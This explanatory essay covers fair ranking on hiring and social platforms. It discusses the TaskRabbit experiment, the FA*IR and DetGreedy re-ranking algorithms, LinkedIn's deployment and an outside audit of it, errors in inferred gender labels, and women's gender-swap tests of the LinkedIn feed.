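A new rating scale corrects the ratings before they reach the ranking model. Hannák and colleagues suggested that a site could instead raise Black workers' ratings by the amount of the measured bias, though they expected this to be controversial. They also suggested showing only each worker's latest few reviews and hiding the total, so that customers would not notice who had fewer.

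### An experiment with 1,079 stand-in customers

The alternative is to leave the scores alone and reorder the list. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested whether this leads people to choose more women. They recruited 1,079 Americans on Mechanical Turk to act as employers. Each participant saw a list of ten workers for each of three jobs (shopping, event staffing and help with moving) and ranked their top four choices from each list.

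The researchers took the profiles from real TaskRabbit searches that returned seven men and three women, with at most one woman in the top five, so that a fair ranking would have an imbalance to correct. They replaced the workers' names with common white names to keep race out of the experiment. Participants saw each worker's completed tasks, share of positive reviews and reliability. The researchers also told them that an algorithm had used the workers' full résumés to rank them, which gave participants a reason to trust the order.

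Each participant saw one of three kinds of ranking:

- TaskRabbit's own order.
- A random order.
- A "fair" order from a re-ranking algorithm developed at LinkedIn, with a target of 42% women, their share of TaskRabbit's workers. It put the women in places 2, 4 and 6.

By the usual formula, the women's average exposure in TaskRabbit's order was between 58% and 70% of the men's. In the fair order, average exposure was nearly equal, at 0.47 for the women and 0.45 for the men. The outcome measure was the percentage of women among the participants' picks. Three of the ten workers were women, so people who chose without regard to gender, position or experience would pick women 30% of the time.

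| Job | First pick: TaskRabbit order | First pick: random | First pick: fair | All four picks: TaskRabbit order | All four picks: random | All four picks: fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

The fair order raised women's share of first picks by 7 to 17 percentage points, but their share of all four picks by only 3 to 5. Someone who picks four people out of ten will probably reach a good candidate in sixth place anyway. Random order produced more than half of the first-pick gain in every job, so much of that gain came from removing TaskRabbit's order.

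A participant's first pick is probably a better guide than all four to hiring on a site where a customer usually needs one person. With four picks, a participant can also deliberately balance the genders. In about one in eight of a sample of 100 longer written explanations, participants said they had tried to do this. Some favoured one gender for one job and made up for it in another.

### Why the effect varied

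How much the fair order helped women depended heavily on the workers' profiles. In one of the three sets, the women had completed far fewer tasks than most of the men. Averaged over the three jobs, the fair order raised their share of the four picks from 18% to 22%. In another set, hardly anyone had much experience, and the women had slightly more than most of the men. Participants already gave them 46% of the picks, and the fair order added only one percentage point. The women gained most in the remaining set, from 18% to 24%. They had completed no tasks and the men two at most, so participants had little reason to overrule the list based on the profiles.

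The type of job mattered too. To isolate the effect of gender, Sühr and colleagues made a second version of every list in which men and women swapped places and everything else stayed the same. In the set with the less experienced minority, women received 18% of the picks for moving under the fair order, while men with the same profiles and positions received 23%. For event staffing, women received 23% and men 18%. Because only gender differed, this is better evidence of a preference than any correlation in the TaskRabbit data.

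A ranking affects whether an employer notices a candidate, but she then chooses according to her own opinion of who suits the job. Sühr and colleagues conclude that employers' persistent preferences, such as for men in moving jobs, weaken the effect of fair ranking. Their results support a narrower claim. Of the three jobs, moving had the largest rise in women picked first, because they started so low, but it still had the smallest share of women across four picks.

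The gain also varied widely around that average, depending on the women's experience. The fair order raised women's share of first picks for moving jobs from 25% to 61% when they had more experience than most of the men, but only from 2% to 9% when they had completed no tasks. Each figure comes from about 60 participants. The overall advantage of the fair order over TaskRabbit's was statistically clear, but the analysis of how the effect varied was exploratory.

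The experiment also differs from a real marketplace. Participants did not have to let the chosen worker into their homes, and they saw all ten candidates on one page without scrolling. Real customers may never scroll down to the tenth candidate, so position could matter more on a real site.

### Equal exposure, unequal hires

Patro and colleagues cite this experiment to support a broader objection, that exposure is a poor measure of what providers gain. They illustrate the objection with a small example that also applies to a site offering help with moving.

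Suppose a customer hires the first person on a list of three with probability 0.6, the second with 0.3 and the third with 0.1. One customer sees a man followed by two women, and another sees a woman followed by two men. Over the two lists, the men's total exposure is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1, and so is the women's.

The first customer has no prejudice, so her list brings the men 0.6 expected hires and the women 0.4. The second customer won't hire a woman for this job. He skips the first name and treats the two men as if they held the first two places, which brings them 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 expected hires. In total, the men can expect 1.5 hires and the women 0.4, even though their exposure, measured from the rankings, is equal.

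A platform could try to compensate by giving women more exposure. If customers who notice a woman are half as likely to hire her as an equally good man, she needs twice his exposure to get the same number of hires. In a list of seven men and three women, putting all three women at the top is just enough, giving them 2.06 times the men's average exposure. If customers are any more prejudiced than that, no order gives women enough exposure, and no ranking will change the decisions of customers who refuse to hire women at all.

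Exposure can also be a misleading measure even when no prejudice is involved. Patro and colleagues point out that a place at the top is worth little to a job candidate once the vacancy is filled, or to a restaurant outside mealtimes. Providers can also exploit a rule that gives every item the same exposure. If two sellers have two items each, each seller gets half the exposure. If one seller adds a disguised copy of an item, that seller has three of the five items and gets 60%. This is a practical concern on Fiverr, where searches list tasks and one worker can offer several.

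### What a platform controls

The usual argument for measuring exposure rather than hires is that a platform controls who is seen but not who gets hired, and nobody can hire a worker they never see. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) attributes to Singh and Joachims the view that exposure is what should be measured, because recruiters give top-ranked candidates far more attention whether or not they hire them. There is also a legal reason. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) note in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* that American employment law forbids hiring quotas, which is why many diversity policies act on the shortlist instead.

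The TaskRabbit experiment supports part of this reply. Moving women up the list led participants to choose them more often, but exposure alone is not enough.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis show that a balanced shortlist can fail even when the hiring manager has no gender bias. Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply, with equally good scores on average, and the shortlist must have ten of each. The algorithm takes the top seventh of the men but the top third of the women, so the shortlisted women have lower scores on average. A manager who judges candidates exactly as the algorithm does will hire the same people she would have hired without the rule. If her judgements were unrelated to the algorithm's, about half of her hires would be women.

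Researchers simulated hiring with data on nearly 800,000 applications to eight technology firms. Equal shortlists did not consistently increase the number of women hired, and for some jobs they made almost no difference. The researchers propose an algorithm that looks for candidates the manager would probably overlook but still find competitive. It brought in substantially more women with little loss of quality, though only in simulation.

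Whether workers are chosen once they have been shown also depends on what the person choosing can see. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 candidate searches by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between 2023 and 2025. The site hides names, photographs, birth dates and gender from its recruiters. Recruiters could look at an algorithm's recommendations before searching the database themselves, or skip the recommendations.

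The lists that recruiters at Jobindex put together on their own were more balanced by gender than the algorithm's recommendations, and more deliberation made them more balanced. The most balanced lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched for more candidates. Human choice therefore partly corrected an unbalanced ranking, whereas in Patro and colleagues' example it undoes a fair one. The recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, so the jobs for which they used them may have differed in other ways from the jobs for which they didn't.

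Hiding personal details is harder for a site like TaskRabbit, where customers meet the worker in person. In 2015, TaskRabbit also offered "Quick Assign", in which a customer described the job and any available worker could take it. Because customers didn't choose the worker, they couldn't discriminate when hiring, though they still could when rating the work.

Checking whether equal exposure leads to equal work requires data on who gets each job. Methods that aim directly at providers' income need the same data. Freelance marketplaces that handle the booking have it. Jobindex does not, because it learns which candidates its recruiters contact but not which ones employers hire.

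## Candidate search at LinkedIn

LinkedIn, the professional networking site, sells recruiters a search tool that ranks its members as candidates for a job. In 2018 the company began using gender to reorder these lists, so that the top results would contain women and men in about the same proportions as the full set of matching candidates. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) describe the system in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* and call it the first large-scale one for fairness in hiring.

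The method is a representation constraint, which sets a minimum or maximum share for a group within the top *k* positions. It doesn't calculate exposure, so it needs much less computing than Singh and Joachims's lottery. With 1,000 candidates, the lottery involves a million probabilities, and Geyik and colleagues doubted that a live search service could solve such problems fast enough.

### FA\*IR and its statistical test

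A designer of such a constraint has to decide how far a list may fall short of its target. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, treat this as a statistical question. Imagine filling each place by tossing a weighted coin that picks the protected group with probability *p*, the target share. A real ranking looks unfair if the coin would rarely produce so few members of the group. For the top *k* places, the test calculates:

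F(*x*; *k*, *p*) = the chance that *k* tosses pick the protected group *x* times or fewer

Here *x* is the number of group members in the top *k*. The ranking fails if this chance is at or below a threshold α, which the researchers set at 0.1. They repeat the test for the top one, the top two and so on down the list, because nobody knows where a recruiter will stop reading.

Suppose the target is 50% women. A list with no women in its first three places passes, because tossing the coin for each place would give that result 12.5% of the time. The chance of no women in the first four places is only 6.25%, so at least one of those places has to go to a woman. The table gives the minimum for some other lengths and targets.

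| Target share | Top 4 | Top 5 | Top 7 | Top 9 | Top 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 40% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The researchers applied the test to results from XING, a job platform used mostly in German-speaking countries. In a search for copywriters, the only woman in the top ten came seventh, so the list failed a 40% target at the fifth place. In a search for economists, a woman came first and nine men followed, so the list passed at the fifth place but failed at the ninth.

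Testing a ranking at every length gives a fair ranking several chances to fail. With ten places and a 50% target, about 13% of rankings generated by coin toss would fail at least one test, instead of the intended 10%. The method therefore lowers the threshold for each test until the overall failure rate is 10%. For a list of 100 places, the threshold becomes 0.0207, which requires at least two women in the top ten and 40 in the top hundred.

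The FA\*IR algorithm then builds a list that passes the test. It puts the protected group and everyone else in separate queues, each sorted by score. It fills each place with the best remaining candidate from either queue, unless that would leave the protected group below its minimum, in which case it takes that group's best remaining candidate. Zehlike and colleagues leave the target to the operator, who might take it from a law, such as Spain's requirement that women make up at least 40% of candidates in larger voting districts.

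The test is most lenient at the top of the list, where attention is greatest. Sorting the six applicants for the software engineering post by score puts the women in the last three places, and that order passes the test with a 50% target. FA\*IR would therefore leave it unchanged, and the women would still get 45% less exposure than the men. Six places are too few for this kind of test to reject a ranking that chance could easily have produced.

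### DetGreedy, step by step

LinkedIn used a stricter rule that is also easier to explain. If a group's target share is *p*, then for every *k*:

*p* × *k*, rounded down ≤ members of the group in the top *k* ≤ *p* × *k*, rounded up

With a target of 30% women, for example, the top 25 must contain seven or eight women, because 30% of 25 is 7.5. The minimum, or floor, protects the group, and the maximum, or ceiling, stops it from crowding out others.

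The algorithm that LinkedIn deployed, DetGreedy (short for "deterministic greedy"), fills the list from the top. At each place *k* it does the following:

1. It checks whether any group has fewer members so far than its floor for the top *k*. If so, it takes the next candidate from that group. If several groups are short, it picks the one whose next candidate has the highest score.
2. If no group is short, it looks at the groups that are still below their ceiling and takes the highest-scoring next candidate among them.
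3. It adds the candidate to the list, updates the count for the group and moves on.

For the six applicants and a 50% target, it works like this:

| Place | Women allowed in the top *k* | Women placed so far | Next man's score | Next woman's score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.77 | Man |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.77 | Woman |
| 3 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.76 | Man |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.76 | Woman |
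| 5 | 2 or 3 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.75 | Man |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | none left | 0.75 | Woman |

The list meets the rule at every place, but the women's average exposure is 0.47, 25% less than the men's 0.63. At every odd-numbered place, a candidate of either gender would satisfy the rule, so the one with the higher score is placed there, and a lead of 0.03 is enough to put men in all three of these places. The new order lowers employers' DCG by only 0.16%. The gap in exposure shrinks as lists get longer. If men and women alternated through 100 places with a man first, the women would get about 5% less exposure than the men.

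DetGreedy would produce the same order however much higher the men scored, which makes it more robust to severe prejudice than proportional exposure. If prejudice halved the women's scores, proportional exposure would aim to give them half as much exposure as the men, while DetGreedy would still give them 75% as much. The disadvantage is that DetGreedy would also keep this order when a large difference in scores is real. In Singh and Joachims' case of men who score about 0.8 and women who score almost nothing, the same alternating order would reduce DCG for employers by 11%.

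Geyik and colleagues prove that DetGreedy always meets the floors when there are at most three groups and enough candidates in each. With two groups, the algorithm could fail only if both needed the same place. Each would then have exactly its rounded-down minimum for the places already filled, but those minimums would add up to less than the number of people already on the list, which is impossible.

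DetGreedy can fail with four groups. Suppose the targets are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and the two best candidates come from the two small groups, one from each. DetGreedy ranks these candidates first and second. Each large group is then due a candidate by third place, but only one of the groups can have that place.

The paper offers three alternatives, including DetConstSort, which revises earlier placements and provably meets the floors for any number of groups. In simulations with two to ten groups, DetGreedy usually kept the ranking closest to the original scores. LinkedIn chose DetGreedy for that reason, because it is simple, and because LinkedIn's gender data has few enough categories for the guarantee to hold.

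LinkedIn runs DetGreedy twice in each search. One model narrows the field and DetGreedy reorders the result, then a second model rescores the remaining candidates and DetGreedy reorders them again. Because DetGreedy works on finished scores, LinkedIn didn't have to change its models. This also suited LinkedIn's system, which applies business rules after scoring, such as removing candidates who already work for the recruiter's company.

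### The live test

To measure the effect, the LinkedIn researchers defined the skew of a group as a logarithm:

Skew@*k* = ln (the group's share of the top *k* / the group's target share)

A skew of zero means the group has exactly its target share, and a negative skew means it has less. MinSkew@*k* is the lowest skew of any group, so it describes the worst-off group.

In the paper's example, 32,000 men and 48,000 women match a search, which makes the men's target 40%. The top 100 contains 20 men, so their skew is ln(0.20 / 0.40) = ln 0.5 = −0.69. (The paper prints −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm.) The women's skew is ln(0.80 / 0.60) = 0.29, so MinSkew@100 is −0.69.

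The measure does not depend on the order within the top *k*. If the target is 50% women, a list of 50 men followed by 50 women has a MinSkew@100 of zero.

LinkedIn tested DetGreedy for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users. A random half saw the reordered lists, and the rest saw candidates in order of score. The score was meant to predict how likely each candidate was to lead to a successful hire.

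| Measure | Sorted by score | DetGreedy |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew@100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent by recruiters | baseline | within 1% |
| Messages answered positively | baseline | within 1% |

A search counted as representative if every gender met its floor at every position. The change in MinSkew means that the worse-off gender's share of the top 100 rose from about 77% to about 99% of its target. The researchers found similar improvements for the top 25 and the top 50. They found no statistically significant change in the number of messages or positive answers, and LinkedIn extended the system to all Recruiter users worldwide.

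The large rise in representative searches is unsurprising, since DetGreedy imposes the rule that the measure checks. The finding about messages is more informative, because it suggests that recruiters found the reordered candidates about as useful as before. But the published totals combine men and women, so they don't show whether women received more messages, and the TaskRabbit experiment is a reason not to assume they did.

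### Where the target comes from

For each search, LinkedIn counts the men and women among all the candidates who match the recruiter's criteria and uses their shares as the targets. Geyik and colleagues treat everyone who matches as qualified, so qualified men and women have the same chance of reaching the top results. The first page also shows the recruiter about the same mix of men and women as the whole pool.

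This choice does not correct for exclusion at the retrieval stage. Suppose 400 men and 400 women could do a job, but the recruiter's keywords match 300 of the men and only 100 of the women, because many of the women describe the same skills in different words. The target for women is then 25%. DetGreedy puts 25 women in the top 100, and the search is perfectly representative by LinkedIn's measure, because the calculation leaves out the 300 women whom the search missed.

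Re-ranking also leaves the total number of women in the results unchanged. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a search that returns 80 men and 20 women on five pages. Re-ranking would put about four women on each page, but the recruiter would have to change the search to bring in more women.

### An outside audit

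LinkedIn's own staff produced the company's results. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, by Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), is what they believe to be the first independent study of the tool, done without the company's permission or knowledge. They quote LinkedIn as saying that more than 5.7 million recruiting professionals use Recruiter and that the platform leads to seven hires a minute.

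The full product costs thousands of dollars a year and is open only to established companies, so the researchers used Recruiter Lite, which costs $170 a month. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches, all made from New York State:

- For 40 searches they used a job title, such as "civil engineer" or "paralegal", and recorded the first 200 results on five consecutive days.
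- For the other 38 they gave real job advertisements to an OpenAI model, which turned the requirements into detailed search terms. They then narrowed each search until it returned few enough candidates for them to collect the whole list, which allowed them to calculate women's share of the pool.

The researchers inferred candidates' gender from first names, using US government records of how often each name is given to girls and boys. For names not in the records, they used commercial services. This left 2.3% of candidates without a label. Two of the researchers also checked 5,700 profiles by hand, using full names and photographs, and agreed with the automatic labels 95% of the time.

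In nearly all the detailed searches, women had less than their share of the top 25. In the researchers' charts, the shortfall almost disappears by about rank 75 to 100. The job-title searches showed a similar pattern for technical roles such as software developer. In searches for human resources managers and interior designers, men had less than their share near the top.

The researchers also estimated the average MinSkew after each of the first four pages of results. It was −0.360 for the top 25, −0.278 for the top 50, −0.247 for the top 75 and −0.213 for the top 100. All four are worse than the −0.011 that LinkedIn reported for the top 100, and the top-100 average is close to the −0.259 that LinkedIn measured before it introduced re-ranking.

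MinSkew overstates the problem for women, however, because it uses the figure for whichever gender is worse off in each search. Chance differences in either direction push it below zero, so even a random order would score lower than −0.011. The averages for each gender measure the problem better.

| Average skew | Women, top 25 | Men, top 25 | Women, top 100 | Men, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
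| Job-title searches | −0.253 | 0.012 | −0.104 | −0.046 |
| Detailed searches | −0.144 | 0.040 | −0.090 | 0.002 |
| Random order | −0.105 | −0.064 | −0.072 | −0.037 |

Women did worse than men in both sets of searches, and the difference in the top 25 was several times larger than under a random order. But results varied a lot from search to search. In the detailed searches, the women's average was not far below what a random order would give and recovered only slightly by rank 100, so these averages show women's disadvantage fading less clearly than the charts do.

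### Does LinkedIn still re-rank?

Behzad and colleagues conclude that LinkedIn probably still adjusts its rankings by gender, since the disparity gets smaller further down the list. This is weak evidence, because a group's share of the top *k* has to approach its share of the whole list as *k* grows, whatever the order. Six of the eight most complete lists contained between 111 and 166 people, so the first 100 places in each of those six held at least 60% of the people listed.

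The shortfall at the top is harder to reconcile with DetGreedy as LinkedIn described it. Rounding can keep women out of first place, as it does with the six applicants, but it can never leave them more than one person short of their exact share. Even after the researchers subtracted the skew that rounding makes unavoidable, women were still well below their share in the top ranks.

The researchers acknowledge that LinkedIn may have changed its system since 2019. The company's gender labels may also differ from theirs, although random errors in 5% of labels would typically change the number of women in a top 100 by only two or three.

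Another possible explanation is that Recruiter Lite shows only people within three steps of the account holder's network, which the researchers estimate at 4.5 million people. Others appear as anonymous entries, which the researchers skipped, and leaving people out can make a balanced list unbalanced. To limit this problem, they found eight searches in which fewer than 1% of candidates were hidden, and women were under-represented at the top of those too. However, all eight were for technology jobs, and even the full set of a few dozen searches, from one American state, may not resemble what recruiters usually look for.

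The audit also covered race, but the race labels were much less reliable. Automatic labels agreed with the researchers' judgements only 72% of the time, even with just two categories, white and other. Neither group was consistently under-represented, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion.

### Women's higher turnover

The researchers repeated many searches over several days, so they could also measure turnover, the share of each gender's top *k* candidates on the first day who were missing from the top *k* on a later day. After allowing for the number of days, women's turnover was 7 percentage points higher than men's in the top 25 and 4 points higher in the top 50. The two did not differ significantly in the top 75 or the top 100.

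In the job-title searches, 81% of the women in the top 25 were no longer there four days later, compared with 73% of the men. Turnover was unrelated to a group's share of the pool, so women's smaller numbers did not explain the gap.

A candidate who drops out of the top 25 overnight may not be seen by a recruiter who returns to the search the next day. The effect on women as a group is less clear. If other women replace those who drop out, the group's total exposure stays the same, but more women share it, each for a shorter time. The researchers couldn't tell whether candidates left the top 25 because someone had hired them or because LinkedIn had reordered the list.

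### When the group labels are wrong

A representation constraint depends on group labels, and LinkedIn's system used inferred gender. A few wrong labels can undo the constraint's effect. Suppose that, among the six applicants, the system labels the third man (0.78) as a woman and the best woman (0.77) as a man. DetGreedy ranks the 0.80 man first, then picks the 0.78 man because it needs a "woman" for second place. The 0.79 man comes third, and the three women fill the last three places.

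The men are back in the top three places, and the women get no more exposure than they would without re-ranking, even though every count is correct according to the system's labels.

This example is extreme, with two of six labels wrong, but the problem is general. If men have higher scores on average, a man mislabelled as a woman tends to go to the front of the women's queue and take the first place reserved for a woman, while a woman mislabelled as a man tends to rank low among the higher-scoring men. Errors therefore do the most harm at the top of the list and in the searches where women most need the constraint.

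*When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson, 2021) tested this with DetConstSort, the LinkedIn alternative that handles any number of groups. The researchers took the error rates of five programs that infer race or gender from names, addresses or photographs, and applied them to simulated data and three real datasets in which they knew the true groups. The programs tended to label members of minorities as white, and the one that analysed faces tended to label women as men.

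These errors often left the re-ranked lists much closer to the original unfair ranking than to the best achievable one. In some cases, re-ranking disadvantaged a group that had not been disadvantaged before. The researchers advise against using inferred labels for fair ranking unless they are extremely accurate.

A system can also use probabilities instead of choosing a gender label for each candidate. If a first name belongs to a woman 70% of the time, the system adds 0.7 to its count of women for a candidate with that name. In *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022) find the most useful ranking that keeps each group's expected number in the top *k* within a loosened limit. For equal representation of two groups, they let a group exceed its limit by roughly 1/√*k*, which is about 10% for the top 100, 20% for the top 25 and 50% for the top four. They prove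 that no method can do much better in general.

If every candidate is equally likely to be a man or a woman, the first two will be of the same gender half of the time, whatever order the system chooses. Over 100 places, such imbalances mostly cancel out. In experiments, the method was somewhat fairer than the alternatives, but its guarantee assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that the errors for different people are independent.

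Another option is to apply a limited random shuffle to the list, without using labels. In experiments for *Robustness through Randomization without the Protected Attribute* (2024), this performed well against DetConstSort under noisy conditions. It can also help groups that nobody thought to label, since a list balanced by age and sex may still be unbalanced in other ways. But without labels, an operator can't promise any particular group a minimum share.

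LinkedIn lacks the race labels that DetGreedy would need. According to Behzad and colleagues, only about 6% of its American members have stated their race or ethnicity. For the rest, the company estimates probabilities from names and locations, combines them to measure fairness across groups, and immediately discards them. This is enough to detect a disparity, but the system can't use race to move a candidate up a list if it keeps no label for her.

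### LinkedIn's two standards

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues (2023) divide LinkedIn's approach to fairness into "equal AI treatment" and "product equity". Equal AI treatment applies to the scores. For Recruiter search, the default standard is predictive parity, meaning a given score should predict the same outcome for everyone. If women with a score of 0.6 are good matches more often than men with the same score, the score is too low for women.

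LinkedIn found such a gap in "People Also Viewed", a feature that recommends profiles. Women went on to form more connections than men with the same score. The company's policy is to look first for a correction that doesn't use gender, but here it decided it had to use gender. Labels with deliberately added errors can protect privacy when LinkedIn measures fairness, but the company would not use them to correct scores, because it would knowingly be giving some people a wrong score. The same objection applies to re-ranking with inferred gender, which moves people up or down according to a label that may be wrong.

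Predictive parity removes errors in prediction but accepts the recorded outcomes as they are. A model that accurately predicts recruiters' prejudice against women therefore meets the standard. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues recognise that the standard may preserve existing inequality, and describe it as a conscious choice. They also point out that members of a group that has rarely used the site may get low scores however qualified they are. They suggest using a small part of the traffic, for instance 5% of sessions, to show candidates whom the model can't yet score accurately and learn from the results.

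They class representative re-ranking as product equity, which covers deliberate efforts to improve outcomes for particular groups. LinkedIn's other measures in this category are aimed at recruiters, who can hide candidates' names and photographs. "Diversity nudges" also notify recruiters when one gender is scarce in their results and suggest other skills or broader criteria. Unlike DetGreedy, a nudge could lead a recruiter to women whom the original search missed. Behzad and colleagues did not see a nudge in any of their searches.

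## Women's posts in the LinkedIn feed

LinkedIn used gender to reorder candidates in its recruiter search. The company says it doesn't use gender at all for its feed, the stream of posts members see when they open the site. In late 2025, many women came to doubt this after changing their profile gender to male and seeing their posts reach more people.

On LinkedIn, the item providers are the people who write posts, and many of them find clients, investors or readers through the site. Rosie Taylor, a British journalist, switched the gender on her profile to male for a week. New weekly subscriptions to her newsletter through LinkedIn rose by 86%, according to AFP's *Women don fake mustaches in LinkedIn 'gender bias' fight* (2025).

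### The tests

The trend began in the summer of 2025, when two entrepreneurs, Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans, asked two men to post the same text as they did, at the same time. The women had more than 154,000 followers between them and the men about 9,400 (Rosseinsky, *Do women really need to pretend they are men on LinkedIn*). Gallop's post reached 801 people, while one of the men's posts reached 10,408 (Davis, 2025, *OK, what’s going on with LinkedIn’s algo?*). That was less than 1% of her followers and more than 100% of his.

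A follower count is a poor guide to how many people will see a post. Gallop has used LinkedIn for 20 years, and many of her followers may have stopped visiting the site or responding to her. The four authors also had different networks and posting histories. With only two women and two men, nobody can tell whether gender or one of these other differences caused the gap.

In November, women began changing their own profiles, which at least kept the author the same before and after the change. *Does white men’s content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?* (Hinchliffe, 2025), *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* (Telford) and *What women ‘bro-coding’ their LinkedIn profiles says about Europe’s tech industry* (Sifted, 2025) collected further results. Most participants counted impressions, the number of times LinkedIn displays a post.

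| Author | What she changed | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosie Taylor | Gender setting only | People reached up 220% | Hinchliffe |
| Chelsea Ranger | Gender setting only | Impressions up 914% in two weeks | Sifted |
| Felice Ayling | Gender setting only | Impressions more than doubled over about three months | Rosseinsky |
| Lucy Ferguson | Name, for 24 hours | Impressions up 818% | Hinchliffe |
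| "Michelle" (a pseudonym) | Gender, name and tone | Impressions up 200% | Davis |
| Megan Cornish | Gender, profile wording and posts | Views up 399% in a week | Rosseinsky |
| Rachel Maron | Pronouns, then gender setting | Reposted content rose from under 150 impressions to 30,717 | Telford |
| Cass Cooper | Profile made to look like a white man's, then a Black man's | Reach fell sharply, then was lower still | Telford |

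Cooper, who is Black, had suspected that the white women's results would not hold for everyone. Telford reviewed hundreds of posts and comments and found both women and men who saw no meaningful change. Sifted reported that some men who changed their gender to female on LinkedIn said their engagement dropped, while others noticed little difference.

The women who made the most changes did not consistently report the largest rises in reach. Ranger kept her name, pronouns and photograph, yet reported a larger rise than Cornish, who used ChatGPT to rewrite her profile and old posts in more "male-coded" language. This could mean that changing the gender setting alone raises reach, or that the rises had little to do with the profile changes.

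### LinkedIn's reply

Sakshi Jain, LinkedIn's head of responsible AI, replied in November that the company's systems do not use age, race or gender to decide how visible a post is. To choose what each member sees, they use hundreds of other signals, including that member's own industry, seniority, network and activity. Her teams had tested some of the women's posts and comparisons. They found that distribution "was not influenced by gender, pronouns, or any other demographic information", in words quoted by Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn’s algorithm promote male profiles over female?*

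LinkedIn also described regular checks on millions of posts. One looks for groups of authors whose posts the system ranks systematically lower, and another looks for groups of readers who get a worse feed. The company says it uses demographic data only for these tests. The statements that reporters quoted include no sample sizes or measured differences, so outsiders cannot tell how small a gap the checks would detect.

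Whether the feed passes the checks also depends on how LinkedIn defines fairness. If it judges the feed by predictive parity, its default standard for recruiter search, a model that correctly predicts that readers will ignore women's posts would pass.

### Why reach might have risen anyway

Several things changed at the same time as the women's profiles:

- **Topic.** Many participants posted about the experiment itself while it was a popular subject. Brandeis Marshall, a data ethics consultant, told Davis that joining a viral trend can raise engagement, and that the system may also have rewarded people who were posting again after a long break.
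- **Wording.** Cornish and Michelle changed how they wrote, so their results can't show what the gender setting did.
- **Timing.** LinkedIn had recently added language models to the feed, and its members were posting 15% more than a year earlier and commenting 24% more. Ayling's three-month rise is too long to put down to one lucky post, but it gave the system and her audience plenty of time to change.

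Reach also varies widely from post to post. Matias (2026) complained that a post about a colleague's article got only 65 of the 10,200 impressions his posts received in one week.

Random variation alone could explain some large increases in impressions. As a rough calculation, suppose each woman's weekly impressions vary at random and fall between half and double her typical figure in about two weeks out of three. If 1,000 women change a setting that has no effect, about 79 will still see their impressions at least quadruple from one week to the next, and about nine will see at least a tenfold rise. The women who see these increases are also the most likely to post about them.

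Many women joined because their reach had recently dropped, which makes a rebound more likely. In the same example, a woman who starts after a week with half her typical impressions has a 16% chance of seeing her impressions quadruple, twice the usual chance.

Drops in reach after switching to male don't prove that the gender setting has no effect. If switching tripled reach, normal variation would still cause a drop for about 13% of participants, compared with half if switching had no effect. The most useful figure would be the share of all participants whose reach rose, but nobody kept a list of everyone who tried. The tests give a reason to investigate, but they can't show whether the setting affects reach.

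### Bias without a gender field

Even if LinkedIn is right about the gender setting, the feed could still disadvantage women through information associated with gender, such as an author's name, writing style, network and past engagement. A test that changes only the setting leaves these the same, so it would miss this kind of bias whether a member or LinkedIn runs it.

The author's name and wording can enter the system at the retrieval stage. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) describes how LinkedIn finds posts from outside a reader's network. A language model turns a text description of each post into an embedding, or list of numbers. The description includes the post's text, its counts of likes and views, and the author's name, headline, job title, company and industry. The model does the same for each reader,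 using her profile and the posts she has responded to. The system then retrieves the posts whose embeddings are most similar to hers.

The engineers trained this model on five million pairs of readers and posts to place each reader's embedding close to those of posts she had responded to. The listed inputs do not include gender, but a first name often reveals it. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of ChatGPT as a hiring manager, assumes that language models associate common first names with a gender, and uses such names to test for bias. If LinkedIn's readers respond less to women's posts, an author's name helps the model predict those responses, and training will tend to make the model use it. No published test shows whether this happens at LinkedIn.

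Professional language could have a similar effect. Carol Kulik, a management scholar at the University of South Australia, told Telford that business language is "very male" and that she would expect the algorithm to be sensitive to gendered language. If readers have mostly engaged with posts about "driving growth" and another post makes the same point in different words, the model may place that post further from the readers who would like it.

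Readers' engagement probably matters more in the final ranking. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that now ranks most of the feed. It predicts whether a reader will spend time on a post, like it, comment on it or share it. LinkedIn had tried a language model for this, but it never outperformed the existing ranker and had trouble representing the strength of relationships between members. A post's popularity and the reader's history with its author remain important inputs to the new model.

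Such a system can amplify the effect of a small prejudice among readers. Suppose readers are 10% less likely to respond to a woman's post, and each round of responses determines how many people see the post next. After five rounds, her post would reach 41% fewer new readers than a man's equally good post, even though the system treated each response the same way.

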